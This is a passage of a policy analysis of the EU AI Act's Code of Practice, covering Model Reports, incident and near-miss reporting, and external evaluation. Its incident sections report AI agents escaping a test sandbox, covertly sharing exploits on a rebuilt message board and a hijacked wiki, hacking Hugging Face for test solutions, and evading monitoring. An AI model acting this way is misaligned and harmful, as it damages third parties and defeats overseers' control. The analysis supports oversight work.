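- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
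- the safety and security mitigations, with the limits of the safety mitigations;
- reports from outside evaluators, or the reason why none took part;
- a high-level description of how the provider expects to develop the model over the next six months.

The samples let the AI Office check some of the answers behind a score, but five can easily miss a scoring error. If an error affects a tenth of the answers, five random samples have a 41% chance of including at least one affected answer (1 − 0.9^5), while fifty would have a more than 99% chance. The five samples are best understood as an initial check, since the AI Office can ask for more.

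The conditions under which the justification would fail may be the most useful part for later supervision, because the provider has to write them down before it knows what will happen. For example, a provider might call the biological risk acceptable as long as nobody finds a reliable way around its filters. If somebody later publishes one, the provider would struggle to argue that nothing important has changed.

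The provider must give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the report is not an application for a licence. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report, including the evaluation results, can come up to 15 business days (three weeks) later. In the meantime the provider sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

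The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been seriously weakened, for instance by a serious incident or a near miss. If the provider makes a change to the model that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must send a new version at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to an established reference model. The provider must give the AI Office each updated version within five business days of approving it internally, with no redactions except those that national security laws require.

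These rules do not cover models that a provider uses only internally. The Framework governs decisions about both development and release, but a provider does not have to send a Model Report until it puts the model on the market.

### The dispute over published summaries

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to a reference model.

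On 9 July 2025, the day before the final Code was published, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament challenged this part of it in written questions to the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that they objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and to weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation.

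Measure 10.2 still contains a duty to publish, so "removal" overstates the change, at least for the published text. But the lawmakers were right to worry that providers could easily avoid this duty. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the provider makes the first judgement. A provider could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public version would reduce no risk.

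Providers can already remove sensitive passages, which addresses industry's worries about trade secrets and attackers, so there is little justification for requiring publication only when it is necessary. A better rule would require providers to publish a summary of every Model Report, but let them redact anything dangerous if they explain the redactions to the AI Office.

It is less certain how much the public would gain. Outside researchers needed no summary to discover two of the 2026 OpenAI incidents described below, which is evidence for outside scrutiny in general. Summaries would help most when the danger comes from something outsiders can't observe, such as a test the provider skipped.

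### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 55, providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The definition is in Article 3(49). It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
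3. a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models, and official guidance doesn't resolve the mismatch. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, from September 2025, concerns only the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9 of the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template sets out what a report should contain but doesn't clarify whether a provider has to file one.

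The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the Act's four outcomes. If a thief copied a model's weights and did nothing with them for a month, the Code would still require the provider to report the theft within five days. The provider could argue that none of the harms listed in the Act had yet occurred, although the theft might count as serious harm to property. Because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two conflict, a signatory could use this argument, unattractive as it is, to try to avoid reporting.

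### Deadlines and contents

Under Commitment 9, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm | First report due after |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

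A power cut has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, probably because failures of infrastructure and security can spread while the authorities wait for a report, and because it takes time to work out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

The reporting deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. This slightly favours companies with poor monitoring, because the deadline never starts if the provider doesn't notice the incident. Measure 9.1 partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them.

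The initial report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also lists the actions the provider has taken or plans to take, and those the provider recommends to the authorities. If the incident continues, the provider sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the incident's resolution, the provider sends a final report, which adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. The provider may mark information it doesn't yet have as missing.

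For example, a provider that learns on 1 March that criminals used its model in a serious cyberattack must file an initial report by 6 March. If it files on 6 March, an intermediate report is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. The provider must keep the documentation for at least five years.

### Where near misses fit

The Act doesn't mention near misses, but the Code does. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, counts three places, in the rules on identifying systemic risks, reassessing the Framework and updating Model Reports. Measure 9.2 is a fourth, as it includes data on near misses among the patterns that a provider must report if they are probably connected to a serious incident.

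No measure requires signatories to report near misses separately, or explicitly requires them to log each one. Some logging is implied, because a provider can't update a Model Report in response to near misses it hasn't recorded. The AI Office therefore learns about near misses late and indirectly, either from an updated Model Report or after one has become a serious incident. The consultation's item on near-miss logging, which also covered reporting, went further than the final Code.

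### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out tasks. They ran inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the test solutions.

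In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters summarises a reconstruction that two OpenAI employees presented at a security conference in August. Copies of the model in separate test runs had turned an internal tool for distributing code into a shared message board, where one copy could post a working exploit for the others to use. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for about two months, until unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI reset the board and closed the holes, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days. The sharing resumed and eventually led to the Hugging Face incident.

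Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

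The extent of the damage is less clear. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries, and two of its entries describe the event differently. The earlier entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), mentions no theft of customer data. The later one, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), adds that the models breached four other platforms and removed data. Both entries can be true if the models took only test solutions and other data that did not belong to customers.

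OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Neither the report nor its filing date is public. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). This contradicts Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post, unless by "the EU" he meant Parliament.

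If the officials are right that OpenAI first connected its models with the attack after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, it told the Commission within five days. But an informal call may not count as an initial report with all the information that Measure 9.2 requires. If OpenAI's staff had recognised their models' role earlier, the deadline would have been earlier too.

### Whether the Act required a report

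Küsters thinks the intrusion probably fell outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models that are on the market. If so, OpenAI filed its report voluntarily. Küsters calls this gap in the reporting duty structural because the most demanding tests take place before release.

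The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, notes in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. This weakens the argument, because an exemption for activity before a model's release can hardly cover a model that people can already buy. OpenAI could reply that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. But the Act's definition includes harm that an incident causes indirectly, so a released model need not have played the main part.

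MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies once a model has left the sandbox, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An accidental escape is not a real-world test in the usual sense, since nobody planned to try the model on Hugging Face. But the exemption is meant to leave research free while its effects stay in the laboratory, and breaking into another company's servers is hard to describe as a testing activity, however it started.

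Even if Article 55 applied, the incident was reportable only if the harm was serious enough. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The intrusion may have caused serious harm to property, and it may have breached data protection obligations if the models reached personal data. The Code is much clearer because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so it had good reason to treat the intrusion as reportable.

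The case for a duty to report therefore seems stronger than the case against, but mainly because a released model happened to take part. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that this intrusion was reportable and that future ones may not be. If the unreleased model had escaped alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the same damage to Hugging Face.

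### Two incidents closer to the line

Researchers also found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other, making roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the company had filed an incident report but would not say when it had done so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly.

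Hennis could not match the wiki to any harm listed in the Act's definition, so OpenAI may have reported more than the law required. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

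Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, which contradicts Regnier's on-the-record statement from eleven days earlier. Regnier's statement is the better evidence, though a report that arrived months after the event could explain some of the confusion.

Both episodes are near misses or close to it. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, its decision not to report is defensible under the Act and the Code. But an outsider can't tell a harmless visit from a failed attack without the agents' records, which OpenAI holds.

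### The Commission's questions

In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. The Commission has since treated Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents together, and in October it sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, explains that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

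In November the Commission asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions that a spokesperson described:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they could say about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

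A year after the duties began to apply, the AI Office had at least two incident reports from OpenAI but still had to ask how many incidents there had been. It can't get that number from reports of serious incidents, because each company decides which events count as serious. If a provider kept an incident log that included near misses, the provider could answer within days, and the AI Office could check which events the provider had judged not serious enough to report.

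If staff can no longer follow a model's reasoning or actions, the incident log will contain only the incidents that caused an outage or a complaint. OpenAI discovered the first message board through an incident of this kind.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said formal proceedings could open in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would rest on a different part of Article 55, which covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Commission would still have to show that the research exemption does not apply. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to hold a provider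 responsible for risks from a model's development once the model is on the market, while a model it never releases stays outside the Act.

### The case for reporting near misses

Aviation has the longest experience with near-miss reporting. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a ridge while approaching Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the approach procedure and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

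The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports of errors and near misses, including their own. It receives around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. Since 2015, aviation staff in the EU have had to report specified safety events within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

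The Hugging Face intrusion followed a similar pattern, except that the first warning came from inside the same company. OpenAI had found the message board, reset it and closed the holes before the models rebuilt it. If OpenAI had been required to report the first board, the AI Office, and perhaps other companies running similar tests, would have had some warning that copies of a model could share exploits. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the intrusion, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that more than one company needed the warning.

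Near misses also provide more data than serious incidents. Suppose a company averages two serious incidents a year and wants to know whether a new safeguard has halved the rate. If it has one incident the following year, it has learned almost nothing, because even with no improvement there would be a 41% chance of one incident or none, assuming that incidents occur independently at a constant rate. If the company also has 200 near misses a year and the number falls to 100, the drop is about seven times the normal random variation. That drop is evidence of fewer serious incidents only if near misses and serious incidents share causes, and if staff report as diligently after the change as before.

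Flying has become far safer since 1974, but the aviation data do not prove that reporting itself saved lives, because many things changed at once. After the Dulles crash, for example, US regulators also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The Dulles case shows one way a report could have prevented deaths, but it does not measure the effect of reporting.

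*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine incident-reporting systems from safety-critical industries. Wei and Heim count events that could have caused harm as incidents. The systems differ, among other things, in whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. "Near-miss reporting" for AI could therefore mean anything from a confidential tip line to a legal duty with fines.

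Küsters draws another lesson from aviation, where independent investigators investigate test flights as well as commercial ones. Under an equivalent rule for AI, providers would report serious failures in the same way wherever they occurred, whether a model escaped from a test or a product failed.

### Objections to wider reporting

Companies fear that an incident report will be used against them. Under the Code's preamble, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has taken the same position. This offers only limited protection, because the AI Office can still open proceedings based on a report, and a court elsewhere may be able to obtain it as evidence.

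American aviation separates receiving incident reports from punishing violations. NASA, which can't punish anyone, receives the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that the person reported within ten days, except for accidents and crimes. The AI Office both receives reports and imposes fines, so a company's lawyers have a reason to advise against reporting anything below the legal threshold. For near misses, the Commission could promise not to base a fine on a prompt and complete report alone. It should not extend that promise to serious incidents, because a company could then escape responsibility for real harm by reporting it.

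Security concerns are a better reason to restrict who sees an incident report than to not file one. An honest account of the Hugging Face intrusion would describe working exploits, and a collection of such accounts in Brussels would be an obvious target for spies. The provider could leave the technical details out of its first report and share them through a secure channel once it has fixed the flaw. Other companies need to know the type of failure before then. The large American developers already have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details of how they use it.

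Over-reporting is the most serious practical problem. Agents produce enormous numbers of transcripts, and Küsters points out that a warning sign that is easy to see in one transcript may be useless across millions. Suppose 100 of 10 million transcripts contain a real near miss. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Sending all of the alarms to an evaluation unit of a few dozen people would make the real ones very hard to find.

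The provider could sensibly log every near miss its staff confirm, send the AI Office regular totals by type, and report individually only the cases in which a model got past a barrier meant to contain it. The first message board and the wiki would each have required an individual report, while an attempt that the sandbox blocked would be reported only in the totals. The Code already allows providers to combine similar serious incidents in one report and to adjust the level of detail to the severity.

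Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model caused the harm. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers after using three different models and some ordinary hacking tools, each provider can say that the attack would have succeeded without its model. The Code therefore sets reasonable suspicion as the threshold for reporting, but a provider first has to know that its model was involved. As far as is publicly known, Hugging Face was aware of a harm for five days in July without knowing whose model had caused it. The victim often holds some of the evidence and the provider the rest, so the AI Office needs reports from both. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the provider may have no evidence.

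## Third-party audits and external evaluation

Providers write their own decision records, incident logs and Model Reports, so the AI Office and the public need a way to check their accuracy. One way is a third-party audit, in which a body independent of the provider examines the provider or a model. There are several kinds, which differ considerably in what they examine and how intrusive they are.

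### Five kinds of outside examination

Suppose a provider commits in its Framework to test, before each release, whether untrained people can use the model to carry out part of a dangerous biological procedure. An outside model evaluation would repeat that test or run a better one. An audit of compliance with the Framework would check whether the provider ran the test when it said it would. A governance audit would check whether a bad result would reach someone with the authority to stop the release. An academic with access to the model might study something the provider never thought to test, such as whether the model gives more dangerous help in Hungarian than in English. An inspection by the AI Office would check whether the provider has met its legal duties.

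| Examination | Object | Access needed | Who usually pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The model, ideally also without safeguards and with its reasoning visible | The provider or the evaluator's donors | The evaluator, within the limits of its contract |
| Compliance audit | Whether the provider follows its own Framework | Test records, logs, decisions and staff | The provider | The provider, or the auditor if the contract allows it |
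| Governance audit | Whether committees, reporting lines and resources are adequate | Board papers, budgets and interviews | The provider | The provider, or the auditor if the contract allows it |
| Researcher access | A question the researcher chooses | The model, sometimes aggregated data on its use | The researcher's funder, while the provider gives free access | The researcher |
| Inspection by the AI Office | Compliance with the Act | Documents and the model, under legal powers | The public | The Commission, subject to confidentiality rules |

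Real projects often combine these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed several developers as organisations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested the developers' most capable internal models and received non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI internally. Each company then approved which of its non-public information could be published.

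The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to a workshop on evaluators, distinguishes these appointees from evaluators whom providers engage. The rest of this section covers the second group.

### From the third draft to the final Code

The AI Office asked about independent external evaluators in its 2024 consultation, in which providers and other stakeholders disagreed about audits. The third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, contained two measures on external assessment, one for before a model goes on the market and one for after. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies found these assessments "burdensome".

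An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to make both measures optional. It proposed that the Code encourage, rather than require, assessment before release, and only if the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacks the expertise to assess those risks, and the provider can find qualified assessors.

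The final Code kept the requirement but placed it in an appendix on model evaluations. Under Appendix 3.5, which Zacherl reproduces, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own staff. This applies to every full risk assessment, and so at least once before the model goes on the market. There are two exceptions:

- the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model;
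- the provider has failed to appoint qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

In the second case, the provider must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exceptions resemble the industry paper's conditions on additional risk and on finding assessors. None of them matches the paper's condition on expertise, so having excellent in-house testers does not exempt a provider from external evaluation. For security, however, Appendix 4.5 calls for independent external reviews only if the provider's internal expertise is inadequate.

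After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning the models produce. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and must not retaliate against evaluators for their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing personal data. Signatories cannot delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

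Appendix 3.5 does not give evaluators the right to publish their findings before release. Their reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, but the public learns only what the contract allows. Evaluators' right to warn the public is therefore strongest after release, when people can already use the model.

The Code does not require outsiders to audit a provider's governance or its compliance with its Framework. The provider carries out the yearly Framework assessment itself and can involve outsiders in its internal assurance as it sees fit, so no outsider has to check whether it kept its commitments unless the AI Office does. The lack of a governance audit requirement is consistent with the 2023 expert survey, in which support was stronger for model audits than for governance audits.

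### Who counts as qualified and independent

An external evaluator is qualified under Appendix 3.5 if it has significant expertise in the risk and experience with model evaluations, has suitable information security, and agrees to protect the confidential information it needs. The provider must give the evaluator adequate access, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

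The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy. The definition sets no threshold for how much income from one provider amounts to dependence, and no waiting period for evaluator employees who previously worked for the provider.

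The AI Office wants to make these criteria more precise by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the participants were positive overall but had questions and concerns. Their suggestions included criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops, so a provider cannot yet cite an official score.

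A scoring system for evaluators would be most useful if the AI Office published the scores. A provider that ignored several high-scoring evaluators could then hardly claim that it had found nobody qualified.

### Could the exceptions swallow the rule?

To rely on the exception for similarly safe models, a signatory must compare its model with a safe reference model on lightweight benchmarks. The new model must score no higher, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyber offence but not for biological weapons.

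A provider could try to avoid outside evaluation by improving its models in small steps. If each new model scores two points higher than the last and the provider calls each gain minor, the tenth will score 20 points higher than the original. The Code's wording makes this difficult. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk assessment, and the Code treats similarly safe models as having skipped parts of that assessment. On the better reading, a model that used the exception for similarly safe models can't become the reference for the next one, so the provider has to keep comparing new models with the original.

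The exception is weaker on behaviour because only known differences count, and a provider that hasn't looked for a new tendency to escape from test environments won't know about it. Capability benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such a tendency, although outside evaluators might.

Whether a provider's search for an external evaluator fails, and so qualifies for the exception, depends heavily on the terms it offers. If it bars publication and insists on choosing the tests, good evaluators may decline. The provider still has to allow for the missing evaluation, but the Code sets no minimum for that allowance. For example, a provider might set a risk tier at 50% and have a model that scores 44% in its own test. A five-point safety margin brings the score to 49%, just below the tier. Adding three more points because no outsider tested the model would bring it up to the tier, but adding half a point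 would not.

How often a provider would search in good faith and still find no evaluator depends on how many evaluators there are. The European Commission counted more than 70 organisations at its first workshop for evaluators in December 2024. That figure overstates the supply, because participants in its evaluator network also include companies and public bodies. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for the July 2026 workshop, which is a better estimate, though it chose some of them partly for their writing on AI governance.

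If ten providers each released three models a year, and each model needed outside testing for all four risks that the Code specifies, 20 organisations would have to share 120 evaluations, or six each. At 20 business days per evaluation, one team at each organisation would need 120 business days, about half a working year. Supply would be tight but sufficient if every organisation could test for every risk, which is unlikely. Shortages are more plausible in a specialised subject such as nuclear weapons than in external evaluation as a whole.

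At present, the exceptions are therefore unlikely to exempt the leading providers from the rule in most cases. Their new flagship models usually outperform the previous ones, and several evaluators already work with them. A smaller provider, whose model attracts less interest from evaluators, is more likely to qualify for the exception for providers that search for an evaluator but fail to find one.

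### The dispute over mandatory testing

The industry paper argues that recital 114 of the Act allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate. This is correct about the text of the Act, as was Padova's 2024 objection to audits. Article 55(1)(b) does not mention external evaluators, although the Commission calls them "a key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risk under that provision.

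But the argument shows only that the law doesn't require external testing of every provider, not that a voluntary code can't include it. A provider that prefers internal testing can decline to sign the code and instead defend its own tests to the AI Office. This may become harder over time, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If most leading providers let outsiders test their models, a provider that doesn't will need a stronger justification for relying on internal tests.

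The paper's practical objections are that evaluation science is immature, external assessors are few, and mandatory assessment would use up limited resources without clear benefit. Cotra (2026) gives some support to the first objection, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a good reason not to treat an outside evaluation as a certificate of safety, but a weaker reason to rely on internal tests alone, since the provider's staff work with the same immature science.

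Industry groups also worry about security. An evaluator with access to a model without its safeguards is another target for thieves, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for giving outsiders secure, deeper access. It compares testing a model only through its answers to studying biology without a microscope. Evaluators can work at the provider's premises on its equipment, which reduces the risk of theft but makes them more dependent on the provider.

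External testing causes limited delay if evaluators start early. Twenty business days is four weeks, and external evaluators can work alongside internal testers. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, so the practice is compatible with commercial releases. The delay becomes serious if a provider brings in evaluators only once the model is finished, or if they find a problem that needs fixing. In the second case, the testing is meant to delay release so that the provider can fix the problem first.

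More than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and CAIDP, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they wanted mandatory third-party testing for models with systemic risk, to make sure that safeguards work and to counter business pressure for faster releases. Two weeks later, the members of the European Parliament who challenged the code's final text complained more broadly that it had weakened risk assessment and mitigation.

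Researchers make a similar case. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The premise that self-assessment is prone to bias is strong, but a signatory is not the sole judge of its model even without outside testers, because the AI Office receives its Model Report and can evaluate the model itself. However, the AI Office has only a few dozen evaluation staff and can evaluate only some models, which strengthens the case for outside testers.

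The two sides disagree less about whether outsiders should replace internal testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that outside assessments can complement but not replace internal safety processes, because internal teams know their systems best. The NTIA, a US government agency, considers internal evaluations more mature at present but unlikely to be sufficient. It adds that pressure to open up to outsiders can make companies examine themselves less rigorously, presumably because staff become careful about what they write down. The Code requires both kinds of testing, so the remaining dispute is mainly about cost and whether outsiders find anything that insiders miss.

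### What outsiders have found

METR (2026) reported in March on an exercise in which an outside tester tried to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage. The exercise is direct evidence that an outsider can find specific faults the company had missed, and that such faults do not always change the overall judgement.

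A second case concerns how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 discussed the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement matters because a provider that sets a threshold is also the first to decide whether its model has reached it.

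External evaluations can also miss problems. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR couldn't establish one with these tasks and had to rely partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic. If Anthropic had withheld that evidence or presented it misleadingly, such a short test might not have revealed the problem.

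These cases don't show how often outside examination helps. Evaluations that find nothing attract less attention, and the internal team might have found the same faults a month later. Providers could produce better evidence by comparing the two teams' results. Suppose internal testers find 20 flaws and outsiders find 15, and five flaws appear on both lists. Together they have found 30 different flaws. Outsiders found a quarter of the flaws that the internal team found (5 of 20), so if they also found a quarter of all flaws, the total would be 60, and 30 would remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easiest flaws. A provider with only an internal team can't make this estimate.

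### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most external evaluations have tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Testing the model cannot reveal gaps in these procedures. The argument is convincing for dangers that arise inside the company, but less so for misuse by customers, who only use the released version.

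Embedded evaluation is meant to close this gap. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, a 27 November 2026 invitation to a workshop on the subject, defines it as giving qualified external evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It can combine model evaluation with an audit of compliance and governance. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such an arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

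Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table summarises the five arrangements.

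| Evaluator | Team or duration | Scope | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments, with access close to that of the company's own risk staff | Anthropic has no veto over publication but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers' control | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
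| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire also publishes findings |

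Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

METR's terms at Anthropic have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic made no redactions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto under the new arrangement.

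Even without a veto, an audited company can redact much of what readers need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust but can't check METR's reasoning.

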